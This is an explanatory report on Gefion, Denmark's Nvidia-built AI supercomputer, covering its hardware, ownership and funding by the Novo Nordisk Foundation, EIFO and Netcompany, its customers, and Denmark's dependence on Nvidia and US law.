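# Gefion, the Danish Centre for AI Innovation and the debate over sovereign AI compute

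## Nvidia's sovereign AI pitch and the machine Denmark bought

Gefion is an AI supercomputer in Copenhagen that started up in October 2024. The Danish Centre for AI Innovation (DCAI), a company set up by the Novo Nordisk Foundation and a Danish state fund, owns it and sells time on it. Nvidia, the American company that designs the chips most large AI models run on, supplied the design and calls Gefion a "sovereign AI" supercomputer. Sovereign AI means, roughly, a country's ability to build and run AI with its own resources. People disagree about how much must be a country's own for the label to apply.

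A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that does thousands of simple calculations at the same time. Engineers first made GPUs to draw images on screens, but they also suit AI models, which mostly multiply large tables of numbers. To train a model, a developer passes data through it and adjusts its internal numbers, sometimes for weeks on thousands of GPUs that must stay synchronized. Inference is running the finished model, for instance each time a chatbot answers a question. An exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second, but a figure in exaflops means little without knowing how precise the calculations are, which matters a good deal in Gefion's case.

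### Why Nvidia tells countries to own AI infrastructure

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, began promoting sovereign AI in late 2023, according to The Economist's *Nvidia’s lucrative new Artificial Intelligence customers are foreign governments*. (Huang resigned in November 2026, according to Kerravala (2026) in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*.) He told governments that every country should have its own AI system, supported by domestic data, national values and local infrastructure. On 28 February 2024, the month before Denmark's announcement, Nvidia published Lee's blog post *What Is Sovereign AI?*, which defined sovereign AI as a nation's capability to produce AI with "its own infrastructure, data, workforce and business networks".

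Lee argues for the spending mostly by analogy. Nations have long invested in domestic transport, communications and healthcare, and AI promises returns on a similar scale, so they should invest in it too. Huang added a sharper argument. VentureBeat's *Why countries are in a race to build AI factories* quotes him as saying countries have realised that "they can't afford to export their country's knowledge, their country's culture" and then have somebody else sell AI back to them. His reasoning is roughly that a country's texts and records are raw material for AI. If a foreign company turns them into a model, the country pays for access to something its own people helped make, and the company decides what the model is like.

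That argument is about models and data, so a room full of GPUs answers it only if someone in the country uses them to train or run models that people use in place of foreign ones. In 2025 Nvidia itself described sovereign AI as having both a physical part, which is mainly what the company sells, and a data part, which includes language models that developers train on a country's language, culture and history.

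Lee's definition also depends on what "own" means. It could mean a machine that stands in the country, one that belongs to somebody there, or one that the country could keep running and replace without a foreign supplier's consent. Nvidia relied on the first and weakest of these meanings when it applied the idea to Denmark. Hogan, in *Denmark Launches Leading Sovereign AI Supercomputer to Solve Scientific Challenges*, wrote that a supercomputer "on national soil" gives a country a foundation for using its own infrastructure. On that reading, a country can depend on Nvidia's chips and software and still be sovereign. Critics noticed this ambiguity early. *The sovereignty trap* (2024), from DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council in Washington, presented sovereign AI as a promise that obscures its own pitfalls.

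### What Nvidia sells and what it earns

Denmark bought a DGX SuperPOD, Nvidia's standard design for a large AI computer, which covers the servers, the network between them and the software that manages both. It came with Nvidia's scientific software, including BioNeMo for drug and protein research and CUDA-Q for quantum computing. According to DCAI's launch announcement, *Denmark’s first AI supercomputer is now operational*, researchers in selected "flagship" areas would also develop solutions jointly with expert teams from Nvidia. That help is valuable to a laboratory that has never used a machine of this size. It also gives a laboratory that builds its methods on BioNeMo with Nvidia's engineers a reason to want Nvidia chips next time.

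On Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) in August, Colette Kress, the company's finance chief and now also its interim chief executive, told investors that Nvidia no longer sells only chips: "we're selling a full stack AI factory platform". "AI factory" is Nvidia's name for any data centre that runs AI, though the European Union uses the same words for a public programme. Kress said that a data centre drawing one gigawatt of power was worth roughly $18 billion in sales to Nvidia in the Hopper generation, to which Gefion's original chips belong. The figure was $25 billion for the next generation, Blackwell, and is $40 billion for the newest, Vera Rubin.

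Countries are also attractive customers because they are less likely to design their own chips. The biggest cloud companies buy about half of Nvidia's data-centre output, and several design their own. Kress described the rest of the market, including sovereign buyers, as customers with "no interest in designing their own custom silicon".

In May 2024 Nvidia called its sovereign business a "multibillion dollar" line. Kress reported on Nvidia's *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) that sovereign revenue had more than tripled in fiscal 2026, the year that ended in January 2026, to over $30 billion. That was about 14 per cent of Nvidia's total revenue of $215.9 billion. In prepared remarks in August 2026, Kress gave growth rates but no dollar figure. Sovereign revenue was up 35 per cent on the previous quarter and was again more than triple the level of a year earlier. For scale, Nvidia took in $115.8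 billion from all customers in the quarter to October 2026.

Kress said that the business behind those figures came primarily through regional "neoclouds", private companies that buy GPUs and rent them out, so "sovereign" here does not mean that a government paid. She argued that a country may give land and power to a local company of this kind in ways it never would to a foreign cloud giant. Nvidia has also begun to guarantee some neoclouds a minimum income in return for a share of their rental revenue above that floor. "In this model, we get paid twice," said Kress, who did not connect the scheme with Gefion. Nvidia's accounts now group together AI data centres "across industries and countries", a category that brought in $40 billion in the August quarter. It includes a great many ordinary companies, so it does not make the sovereign share easier to see.

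Denmark is a small part of Nvidia's sovereign business. Kress named Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom as the main sources of sovereign revenue in fiscal 2026. The whole initial commitment to Gefion, about $98 million, equals a third of one per cent of that year's sovereign sales. The machine was probably worth more to Nvidia as an early example to show other governments than as an order.

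### The announcement and the launch

The partners announced the project in March 2024, both in Copenhagen and at Nvidia's GTC conference, and said it would fill a gap. According to DCAI, Denmark had no GPU-accelerated supercomputer, and a consultation with researchers and companies had identified access to computing power as a main obstacle to AI work in the country. Nadia Carlsten, DCAI's chief executive at the time, put the time from announcement to completion at six months. A standard design helps a project move that quickly because the buyer does not have to work out how the parts fit together. Eviden, a French firm, assembled and installed the machine in a data centre owned by the American company Digital Realty.

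On 23 October 2024, King Frederik X, Huang and Carlsten switched Gefion on at a ceremony in Copenhagen. This was symbolic, as DCAI was still preparing the system for customers and a pilot phase with a few selected projects came before general use.

Huang used the occasion to repeat his general case. He said Gefion would be "a factory of intelligence", and that just as every country needs communications, transport and healthcare, "the fundamental infrastructure of any country surely must be the manufacturer of intelligence". Huang said Denmark was one of a handful of countries to have begun. (By August 2026, Kress was citing 35 new Nvidia-powered AI supercomputers in Europe alone.) In DCAI's announcement, the Danish minister for industry, Morten Bødskov, talked about new opportunities for Danish enterprises, the green transition and competitiveness in world markets, but did not mention sovereignty.

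Two years later, the word "sovereign" had become central. In November 2026 two other ministers, Martin Lidegaard and Christina Egelund, attended the presentation of a new investment in DCAI. The money was meant to spread secure and sovereign AI, according to B.T.'s *Investering i supercomputer skal udbrede sikker AI* (2026).

### The hardware and the "six exaflops"

DCAI launched Gefion with 191 Nvidia DGX H100 servers. Each server has eight H100 GPUs, which do the heavy arithmetic, and two Intel processors, which supply them with data and run the general software. The trade publication Data Center Dynamics listed the totals as 1,528 GPUs and 382 Intel processors.

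The network lets Gefion's 191 computers work as one. During the training of a large model, each GPU works on part of the job and must exchange results with the others before the next step can begin, so a slow link leaves expensive chips idle. Gefion uses Nvidia's Quantum-2 InfiniBand, a supercomputer network, with a 400-gigabit-per-second connection for each GPU.

Gefion's performance is usually given as six exaflops. The Next Platform's *The Great Danes Get A Supercomputer For AI And Maybe HPC* (2024), an article in a trade journal on high-performance computing, gives the numbers needed to reconstruct that figure. A bit is a binary digit, and the more bits a chip uses for each number, the more exactly it can represent that number. With 16-bit numbers, an H100 chip peaks at just under a thousandth of an exaflop, and Gefion's 1,528 chips together reach 1.51 exaflops. With less precise 8-bit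 numbers, the chips can do twice as many calculations, which raises the total to 3.02. The last doubling relies on sparsity. If half the numbers in a model are zeros, in a pattern the chip can recognise, it can skip the multiplications that involve them. Counting the skipped multiplications as if the chip had done them gives 6.04 exaflops.

| Type of calculation | Gefion's peak, in exaflops |
|---|---|
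| 64-bit, general circuits | 0.051 |
| 64-bit, matrix circuits | 0.102 |
| 16-bit | 1.51 |
| 8-bit | 3.02 |
| 8-bit, half the numbers zero | 6.04 |

The six-exaflop figure is arithmetically correct, but it describes the most favourable case. Developers often use 8-bit numbers for inference and sometimes for training. However, a model does not normally come with half its numbers set to zero in the right pattern, so somebody has to prune it that way and check that it still works. A developer training a model at 16 bits can get at most 1.51 exaflops, and a real program will stay well below that because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. The 64-bit rows matter to scientists who simulate weather or molecules by traditional methods, which need high precision. For them, Gefion is about a hundredth as fast as the headline figure.

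Hogan called Gefion "one of the world's fastest AI supercomputers", but The Next Platform was more accurate in writing that it "is not a particularly large AI supercomputer". Because Gefion was built for AI, it is best compared with other AI clusters, and many of the largest belong to companies that never enter rankings such as the Top500, the standard list of supercomputers. The Next Platform expected tens of companies to own hundreds of thousands of GPUs each and hundreds of organisations to own thousands. Gefion falls near the bottom of the second group. It compares better with ranked supercomputers. A reader who commented under The Next Platform's article calculated that 51 petaflops (thousandths of an exaflop) at 64 bits would put Gefion in the top 25 of the June 2024 Top500. It was also a big machine for Denmark, with about three times the 64-bit capacity of the country's 3 per cent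 share in LUMI, a European supercomputer in Finland.

Gefion's H100 chips were also at a disadvantage because of their age. They dated from 2022 and 2023, and Nvidia was already increasing production of their Blackwell successors when the king turned Gefion on. The Next Platform supposed that DCAI would have preferred Blackwell chips if it could have got them.

### What the machine consists of now

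Accounts of Gefion's present hardware differ slightly. DCAI's *An AI supercomputer for Innovation at scale*, a page with a 2026 copyright date, lists more than 1,540 GPUs, a mix of H100s and newer B300s, and 110 petabytes of storage (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). EconoTimes' *Netcompany Agrees to Invest DKK 325 Million in Gefion Operator* (2026), a report of 10 November, still gives the figure as 1,528 H100s. Most likely, DCAI has added a very small number of B300s, which belong to the Blackwell generation, and EconoTimes repeated the launch figure. Nvidia sells the B300 in servers of eight, and two such servers would bring the original 1,528 GPUs to 1,544. DCAI has not published a breakdown that would settle the question. Either way, about 99 per cent of the GPUs are the ones that were there in 2024.

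In August 2026, Computerworld's *Den danske supercomputer Gefion genopstår i ny version* (2026) reported that Gefion was returning in a new version focused on generative AI and large open-source models. That October, Computerworld's *Investerer kvart milliard kroner i dansk supercomputer* (2026) described preparations to spend a quarter of a billion kroner on technology that would bring Denmark into the same league as the American heavyweights. By comparison, Amazon's cloud division alone is adding two million Nvidia GPUs by the middle of 2028, about 1,300 times as many as Gefion has.

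The age of the H100s matters more now that DCAI and its investors see demand moving from training towards inference. Operators that sell inference compete on the cost of each answer, where newer chips have a large advantage. In February 2026 Kress cited tests in which Nvidia's latest Blackwell systems produced output at up to 35 times lower cost than Hopper, though this is a best-case figure from a company selling the newer chips. On the same call, Kress said that Hopper chips, and much of the generation before them, were sold out in the cloud. DCAI's chair, Nana Bule, likewise said in November that Gefion was approaching full capacity.

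## Who owns Gefion, who pays for it and who uses it

### The foundation's plan

Gefion started as a project inside the Novo Nordisk Foundation, the Danish charitable foundation that controls the drug maker Novo Nordisk. Morten Bache, a scientific director there, described its history in an August 2024 slide presentation, *Gefion AI supercomputer*. Foundation staff began mapping Denmark's need for GPUs in 2023. The board then endorsed a GPU project, followed by negotiations with a partner, and made its final decision in time for the March 2024 announcement. The outside advisers and contractors included Nvidia and Eviden, the eventual suppliers. Nadia Carlsten became DCAI's first chief executive only a week before Bache's presentation, so the foundation had drafted the access rules before the company that would apply them had anyone in charge.

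Bache's case for the purchase was mostly about scale. Danish institutions had been buying GPUs in small, uncoordinated lots, which the foundation believed made big AI projects impossible in Denmark. Researchers at Denmark's AI Pioneer Centre complained that they often had to team up with foreign colleagues, who had the machines, to carry out their own ideas. The foundation was already spending about DKK 200 million a year on data science and AI, but that programme did not pay for computing infrastructure. Bache also pointed to Sweden, where the Wallenberg foundation had funded a national AI machine.

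According to DCAI, the foundation committed approximately DKK 600 million to the centre's initial costs. The Export and Investment Fund of Denmark (EIFO), a state-owned company that finances exports and invests in Danish firms, put in DKK 100 million for 15 per cent of the shares. Public money made up about a seventh of the initial funding. DCAI is a limited company, but Datacenter Forum's *Danish Centre for AI Innovation* notes that its founders said it would reinvest all its revenue. That pledge rules out dividends but still allows DCAI to charge enough to make a profit, which it needs because it must replace its chips every few years.

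### Access and its cost

Under the model in Bache's slides, a user must have a Danish affiliation, accept a charter covering ethics and other matters, get approval from an access committee, and pay. Universities, hospitals, ministries, municipalities and companies of any size can apply. Companies pay a rate that covers the full cost, and academics pay a reduced rate. Some academics pay nothing because the Novo Nordisk Foundation or another funder buys computing time and hands it out as grants. Bache described this access as "free", in quotation marks, and told the foundation's grant-holders to budget for computing in every project.

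The slides contain no prices, but the purchase cost gives an idea of what DCAI has to recover. The machine cost about DKK 700 million. Spread over five years of round-the-clock use, that is roughly DKK 10.50, or $1.50, per GPU per hour, before electricity, rent and staff. If DCAI sells only half the hours, it has to recover DKK 21 from each hour it sells. A laboratory that trained a model on 256 GPUs for two weeks would account for about DKK 900,000 of the purchase cost at full use and DKK 1.8 million at half use. DCAI's actual rates may be quite different, but utilisation, the share of available computing time that customers use, matters so much to a business like this because nearly all the money is spent before the first customer arrives.

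The foundation also planned to admit users in stages, according to how sensitive their data was. After the pilot phase, Gefion would open in 2025 to projects with non-sensitive data, and large customers could have a "private server" arrangement. A certified cloud service for health records and other sensitive data would follow in 2026. Bache pointed out that biomedical research on mice or cell lines could begin at once, but clinical research would have to wait because it uses sensitive data almost exclusively. Hospitals, an obvious customer for a machine paid for by a medical foundation, could therefore make little use of Gefion for its first year or more.

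### The customers

The Danish Meteorological Institute is the clearest example of a public user. In May 2025 it signed a multi-year agreement to develop its next generation of weather models on Gefion, according to Datacenter Forum (2025). In an earlier pilot project, AI models trained on the machine came close to the accuracy of the institute's long-standing forecasting model. This use best fits Nvidia's sovereignty argument, since a Danish public body is training a model that Danes will rely on.

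Novo Nordisk is also a customer. In DCAI's announcement, Nvidia's Rory Kelleher said Gefion would help such companies turn their own data into models for drug discovery. Kvantify, a quantum software company, uses Gefion to simulate quantum computers. EconoTimes reported that Gefion also had users in defence and health care by November 2026. These examples don't show how computing time is divided between universities, public bodies and companies, and one large industrial customer could easily use more than dozens of academic groups.

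DCAI has also looked for partners to sell on its behalf, and announced a joint sales effort with TDC Erhverv, the business arm of a Danish telecoms company, in *Danish AI supercomputer set to accelerate digitalization and the use of AI*. TDC Erhverv adds encryption, data connections and advice, so customers do not have to assemble these themselves. In a TDC Erhverv survey, only one in four Danish companies had managed to implement AI to some degree, and fewer than one in ten to a high degree, which suggests why DCAI needed the help. Companies at that stage have little use for a bare cluster of GPUs, though they might want what others could build on it.

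### A difficult start and a change of course

Carlsten, who had worked on AI and quantum projects at Amazon's cloud division and SandboxAQ, left in March 2026. DCAI said she had chosen to step down now that Gefion was "operating at scale", and that its commercial customer base was growing rapidly. Computerworld's *Derfor lægger den danske supercomputer Gefion kursen helt om* (September 2026) gave a less favourable account of the early period, describing low utilisation, a product that was complex to use and a deficit of at least DKK 100 million.

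Both accounts can be true, since a customer base can grow fast from almost nothing. The deficit may also partly reflect depreciation. If DCAI writes off a DKK 700 million machine over five years, it records a cost of DKK 140 million a year. It could then cover all its electricity, rent and salaries from sales and still report a loss of more than DKK 100 million. Such a loss doesn't use up cash, but it means that customers are not paying enough to replace the machine when it wears out, so the owners have to provide the money again.

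Martin Svensson took over as chief executive in the summer of 2026. Another man seems to have held the job briefly in between, because Computerworld's *Supercomputer* page carried a headline that August about Gefion's chief leaving for "his" new job in European AI. Computerworld described Svensson's task as making Gefion easier to use and building a sustainable business in a market that had changed much faster than expected.

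His answer is to move from training large models to inference on smaller open-source ones. Open-source here means that the developer has published the finished model, so anyone with suitable chips can run it. The commercial reason is that there are many more offices using AI assistants than laboratories training large models, and the offices' demand is steadier. A laboratory needs hundreds of GPUs for a few weeks and then perhaps none for months, along with engineers who can keep such a job going. An office sends requests every working day and needs no such engineers.

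The change leaves DCAI with a machine that its founders designed for something else. A smaller model fits inside a single server, so the fast network between Gefion's servers adds little. DCAI will also be selling what many other companies sell, and customers can compare prices easily. That helps explain October's hardware order of about DKK 250 million, more than a third of what the whole machine cost two years earlier. Computerworld called the purchase something of a gamble and reported that DCAI was also preparing to hire a lot of people.

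In November, Nana Bule said Gefion was nearly full, only two months after Computerworld reported low utilisation. That report covered the start-up period, and demand may well have caught up since. "Full" can also mean that customers have reserved the GPUs, even if they aren't using them all. A company that rents a private server keeps its GPUs even when it has no work for them, so DCAI could sell out while part of the machine stood idle. Bule gave no percentage, and she was speaking at the announcement of new money for expansion, where a full machine would help justify the investment. Her claim is plausible, but it doesn't prove that Danish researchers and companies have found enough work for 1,500 GPUs.

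### Netcompany buys in

The new money came mainly from Netcompany, Denmark's largest IT company and a major supplier to the public sector. On 10 November 2026 it agreed to pay DKK 325 million for a stake in DCAI. *Netcompany skyder 325 mio. kr. i dansk supercomputer* (Elkjær, 2026) reported that these were new shares, so the money went to DCAI and not to its existing owners. EIFO was to add DKK 150 million and the foundation an undisclosed amount, for a total of about DKK 500 million. The price valued DCAI at DKK 875 million before the new money, according to EconoTimes.

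Those figures imply most of what the partners did not disclose. EIFO and Netcompany ended up with equal shares, so EIFO's holding must also be worth DKK 325 million at the price Netcompany paid. EIFO's new investment accounts for DKK 150 million of that, and its old shares account for the remaining DKK 175 million, which is exactly 20 per cent of DKK 875 million. The foundation's contribution must have been between about DKK 20 million and 25 million, which is small compared with its original DKK 600 million.

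| Owner | Share before (implied) | New money, DKK million | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novo Nordisk Foundation | 80% | about 20–25 (implied) | 52.6% |
| EIFO | 20% | 150 | 23.7% |
| Netcompany | none | 325 | 23.7% |

EIFO had held 15 per cent at the launch, so its stake must have grown since then. The most likely explanation is an extra investment in 2025. EIFO's *Halvårsrapport 1. halvår 2025* (2025), its report for the first half of that year, lists DCAI among its joint investments with the foundation but gives no amount. The numbers would fit if the foundation had added DKK 100 million and EIFO DKK 75 million after the launch. Together they would then have invested DKK 875 million, split 80 to 20, and Netcompany would have bought in at a valuation equal to that total. This is a guess from round numbers. If it is right, Netcompany accepted a price with no deduction for two years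 of losses and ageing chips, and the valuation is not evidence of whether DCAI has become more valuable.

The foundation still has a majority, but its stake has fallen from 80 to 52.6 per cent. Danish company law normally requires two-thirds of the votes to change a company's articles of association, so the foundation can no longer do this without the agreement of EIFO or Netcompany, assuming all shares carry equal votes. Netcompany also gained the right to nominate one of DCAI's four directors, and its chief executive, André Rogaczewski, was expected to take the seat.

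Netcompany supplied 65 per cent of the money in the round and the state fund about 30 per cent, although Tech.eu's *Denmark backs sovereign AI ambitions with €67M investment in Gefion operator DCAI* (2026) made it sound like a government programme. The minister for business, Martin Lidegaard, also presented it as a public cause, telling Ritzau, in B.T., that "we" were investing in Europe's digital sovereignty and ability to compete. EIFO's chief executive, Peder Lundquist, gave a more commercial reason. He expected Danish demand for AI capacity to grow at least sixfold within five years, or a little over 40 per cent a year.

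Netcompany was already a Gefion customer. In December 2025, Netcompany (2025) announced that EASLEY AI, its platform for building AI assistants, was running on Gefion and that its other AI products would gradually follow. Rogaczewski argued that European authorities had plenty of ideas for using AI but held back because the models and infrastructure were largely outside Europe. If he is right, a Danish machine removes one of the obstacles, and Netcompany has a product to sell to the authorities that held back.

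DCAI's announcement, *Denmark leads the way in sovereign AI*, cited an estimate that AI could bring Denmark's public sector productivity gains of up to DKK 55 billion a year by 2040, the equivalent of about 100,000 full-time jobs. This upper estimate covers all AI in the public sector, on any computer. It does not measure Gefion's contribution, which is whatever authorities do on Gefion that they would not otherwise have done with a foreign service.

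### Whose priorities the machine serves

The Novo Nordisk Foundation has had more say than the Danish state over what the country's AI supercomputer is for. A Danish foundation of this kind has no owners, and its board must follow its charter and answers to a regulator, not to voters. Bache's slides limited Nvidia's expert help to drugs and biotechnology, health care, the green transition, quantum computing and basic AI research. These are largely the foundation's own interests, and its chief executive, Mads Krogsgaard Thomsen, said that Gefion "fits very well" with its vision of better health and sustainability. The slides listed robotics, agriculture and a Danish language model as possible uses, but not among the fields that would get Nvidia's help. Researchers with an idea for a pilot project were to contact Bache himself.

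In its defence, the foundation paid six-sevenths of the initial bill for something the state had not built. Researchers outside the favoured fields are no worse off than before, and can still apply. This defence would weaken if governments began to treat foundation money as a substitute for public provision rather than an addition to it. The model is already spreading. In 2025 the same two investors put about DKK 600 million into QuNorth, a company that will buy and run a quantum computer, as the Danish business ministry (Erhvervsministeriet) announced in *Massive Quantum Investment Secures Denmark the World's Largest and Strongest Quantum Computer*.

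Gefion's owner also controls one of its customers. The foundation wholly owns Novo Holdings, the controlling shareholder of Novo Nordisk. If Novo Nordisk pays the full rate, as the access model requires of large companies, its fees help keep Gefion running for other users. If it paid less, a charitable foundation would be subsidising its own drug company. Publishing the rates it pays would be an easy way to settle the question.

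When a university group spends a grant from the foundation on Gefion, the money becomes revenue for a company that the foundation controls. The foundation does not get the money back to spend on something else, because DCAI uses it for electricity, staff and new chips. In effect, the foundation is subsidising the machine through the researchers, who get computing time out of it. A more serious problem is that this revenue is poor evidence that the market wants Gefion. A grant that can only be spent there also prevents researchers from looking for a better price. Netcompany, a listed company, has owned nearly a quarter of DCAI since November, so charitable money that makes DCAI more valuable also benefits Netcompany's shareholders.

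Netcompany's conflict of interest is the hardest to resolve through good intentions alone. It owns part of DCAI, buys computing time from it and sells AI services that run on Gefion. It also plans to supply Feniks Governance, software that will manage and secure access to Gefion's computing resources. It is not unusual for a large customer to own a stake in its supplier, and Netcompany brings DCAI the steady demand that Gefion lacked at first. With one director in four, it cannot outvote the others. But other firms, including TDC Erhverv, also want to sell services on Gefion, and they would depend on a rival's software for access. This matters little while there are spare GPUs, but when Gefion is nearly full, someone has to decide every day whose work runs first, and those decisions are made well below board level.

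## What Denmark controls and where it depends on Nvidia and the United States

Gefion's owners are Danish, but an American company owns the building and other American companies made nearly everything inside it. How much control Denmark has depends on which part of this arrangement is considered. *AI Compute Sovereignty*, by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, divides sovereignty into three levels: how much AI computing power is on a country's territory, the nationality of the data centres' owners, and the nationality of the chip suppliers.

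Gefion is in Denmark and uses American chips, but it is harder to say which company operates it, because Digital Realty owns the data centre and DCAI owns the computers. The same ambiguity arose in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026), which classified 775 data-centre projects outside the United States. The paper counted a company as an operator if it ran the data centre or provided cloud services from it. At Gefion, Digital Realty runs the data centre and DCAI provides the cloud services.

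As Gefion's operator, DCAI decides who gets computing time and administers the servers, which for most purposes is the control that matters. Having a domestic operator makes Gefion unusual. Richardson and colleagues found that, by investment value, American companies operated 56 per cent of the AI projects in their sample and domestic companies only 19 per cent. These figures are rough because a quarter of the value had no identifiable operator.

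| Layer | Who supplies or runs it | Country |
|---|---|---|
| Building | Digital Realty | United States |
| Installation | Eviden | France |
| Operation and access | DCAI | Denmark |
| GPUs, servers, network | Nvidia | United States |
| General processors | Intel | United States |
| Storage platform | WEKA | United States |
| System and scientific software | Mostly Nvidia | United States |
| Models | Chosen by customers | Varies |
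| Data | Held by customers | Mostly Denmark |

Denmark needs little more from Eviden, whose support covered only the start-up phase. DCAI could replace WEKA, though copying up to 110 petabytes to another system would be slow. Nvidia is much harder to replace, and its ability to supply DCAI depends on the American government.

### Export rules

American export controls have not kept Nvidia's chips out of Denmark, but the rules have changed twice in less than two years. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted the world into three tiers. Arnold & Porter (2025) listed Denmark among the 18 foreign destinations in the top tier, where buyers could expect approval. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. On 19 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the American export control agency, formally removed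 most of it and introduced new controls, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes.

Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to several groups of countries, including those under American arms embargoes, and to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Denmark is not among them. The requirement also covers companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in an embargoed country (Holland & Knight, 2026), but DCAI's owners are Danish. DCAI can therefore keep buying from Nvidia much as before.

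The new rule also covers how owners use their chips. A licence is required if a data centre anywhere provides more than a set amount of computing to companies from China, Macau or the other embargoed countries. A chip's score is its operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, and the limit is a total score of 12 million. Gefion's 1.51 exaflops at 16 bits give it a score of about 24 million, so DCAI could rent nearly half the machine to Chinese companies before reaching the limit. That is unlikely, because users need a Danish affiliation. But the control applies to changes of use after delivery, even if the chips' current owner had no part in the original export, so the United States is claiming a say in whom a Danish company may serve with a machine it already owns.

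Singapore's case is more worrying for Denmark. Singapore was one of Nvidia's five main sovereign markets in fiscal 2026, yet the licence requirement took effect the day BIS published it, before the public comment period. The rule exempts qualifying buyers with American headquarters or an American parent. If BIS ever applied the same terms to Denmark, DCAI would need licences and an American cloud company in Copenhagen might not. Danish ownership, which protects Gefion in other ways, would then be a disadvantage.

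Such a change would delay new chips but leave Gefion running. It might also delay some repairs and technical help, because the controls extend to associated software and technology. The change seems unlikely at present, because BIS (2026) says it wants the world to adopt American technology for legitimate commercial purposes, and Denmark buys that technology.

### CUDA and the next set of chips

Developers program Nvidia's GPUs through CUDA, Nvidia's software platform for its own chips. Many never write CUDA code themselves and instead use a general framework such as PyTorch, which passes the calculations to Nvidia's libraries. A team that runs a popular open model this way can often move to another make of chip, such as AMD's, with modest effort, because other people have already adapted the software. A laboratory that has written its own CUDA routines, or built its methods on BioNeMo, has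 to rewrite code to switch, check that the new results match the old ones and then make the program fast again.

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), a paper on American policy, treats developers' reliance on software like Nvidia's as an advantage for the United States. It argues that easy access to American computing increases this reliance and makes developers less inclined to build alternatives "with less US oversight". The paper is about rented cloud computing, but a Danish laboratory learns the same software whether it rents GPUs in Virginia or Copenhagen.

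DCAI's move towards inference on open models should reduce its dependence on Nvidia somewhat, because that work is the easiest to move between chips. However, its choice of software may increase that dependence again. DCAI's *Gefion Confidential* describes the secure service it sells to organisations with sensitive data. The service comes with Nvidia AI Enterprise, a commercial software suite, and offers "end-to-end solutions from NVIDIA" for both training and inference.

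DCAI depends on Nvidia most when it has to buy new chips. In principle, Nvidia can charge DCAI more than a competitor would, up to the point where switching becomes cheaper. Most of the work of switching would fall on DCAI's customers, who would have to adapt their programs, so DCAI might lose some of them if it chose the cheaper machine. Nvidia also decides who gets new chips first. DCAI announced that it would be among the first in Europe to receive Nvidia's DGX B300 systems. This early access is a benefit of being one of Nvidia's showcases, but Denmark has no right to the same treatment next time.

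### American law and data stored in Denmark

The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lets US authorities demand data from technology providers even when the data is stored in another country. According to Global Data Review (2019), it covers providers of certain services if they are subject to US jurisdiction and have the data in their "possession, custody, or control". The act does not define that phrase, according to *Defining the Scope of Possession Custody or Control* (2020).

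DCAI holds its customers' data but has no American parent company. Its position is strong but not absolute, because a foreign provider can still come under American jurisdiction in some circumstances, for example through its business in the United States. Digital Realty is plainly subject to American law, but it supplies space and power to customers who run their own equipment. The Uptime Institute (2025), a data-centre research and advisory organisation, says that such landlords are not subject to the act "in the same way" as cloud companies because they do not manage or control data.

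A landlord's position under American intelligence law is less clear. Goitein (2026), in *Testimony of Elizabeth Goitein*, told the Senate that Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows the government to collect the communications and other personal information of foreigners abroad without an individual court order. The government does this partly by ordering "electronic communication service providers" to help. According to ZwillGen, an American law firm, the surveillance courts appear to have excluded from that definition companies that merely had access to the equipment on which others stored or sent communications. Congress widened the definition in response in 2024, and the Brennan Center has argued that it is already public knowledge that data centres for cloud computing "may be served Section 702 directives". That version of the law was due to expire in April 2026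 unless Congress renewed it. It is also uncertain whether such a directive could make an American landlord act inside a building in Denmark, where Danish law applies.

Even if Digital Realty complied with an American order, it could do little more than let someone into the building. If DCAI encrypts the stored data and Digital Realty doesn't have the keys, someone who removed a disk couldn't read it. For customers concerned about American access, who holds the keys therefore matters more than the nationality of the building's owner.

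In December 2025 DCAI announced that it had been certified to ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and had completed independent audits of its cybersecurity and privacy controls. The certification and audits are good evidence that DCAI handles data carefully, but they do not cover what an American court could order an American supplier to do.

In May 2026 DCAI connected Gefion to ServiceFabric, Digital Realty's network linking data centres and cloud services at more than 600 locations. Customers can now use Gefion even if their own systems are abroad or in a public cloud. In doi.dk's *Companies and researchers now have access to Danish AI supercomputer* (2026), Pernille Hoffmann, Digital Realty's Nordic managing director, said that because Gefion is in Denmark, using it ensures that data stays there. This is true of data that a customer keeps only on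 Gefion, but if a company copies records to Gefion from an American cloud, US authorities can still demand the originals under the CLOUD Act. DCAI's Ali Syed said more cautiously that the connection makes it easier to move out of a public cloud.

### A hospital's records on Gefion

Hvidovre Hospital, near Copenhagen, already uses Gefion for sensitive data. Its department of obstetrics and gynaecology has nearly a petabyte of health data, including medical records, images and biological data, according to DCAI's *Advancing Women’s Health with Sovereign AI and Secure Storage on Gefion*. Researchers there are training models to detect adenomyosis, a painful condition of the uterus, in 3D scans. A specialist can take 30 minutes to review one patient's scans, and the team wants to reduce that to less than a minute.

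Suppose such a hospital also wants to summarise patient records with an open language model. It downloads the model's files from a foreign developer and stores them on Gefion. The developer then can't see how the hospital uses its copy and has no practical way to take it back. The hospital sends the records over a private connection, and the model processes them on GPUs that DCAI owns.

Nvidia would not normally see any of this. It might learn something if DCAI sent it error logs or let its engineers into the system to fix a fault, but DCAI can refuse or limit both. Nvidia couldn't easily stop the model, since an H100 doesn't need Nvidia's permission to run, but it could withhold updates, advice and new chips. The lack of security updates would probably be the first serious problem, because a hospital can't responsibly process patient records for long on software with known vulnerabilities.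 Broken GPUs would be easier to handle. If the model fits in one server, DCAI can move it to another of the 191 and use the broken one for parts.

The American government could order Digital Realty to hand over what it has, which should not include readable records. The government could also try to compel DCAI, which would have to consider Danish and EU privacy law before complying. An intelligence agency could try to break in under any ownership arrangement.

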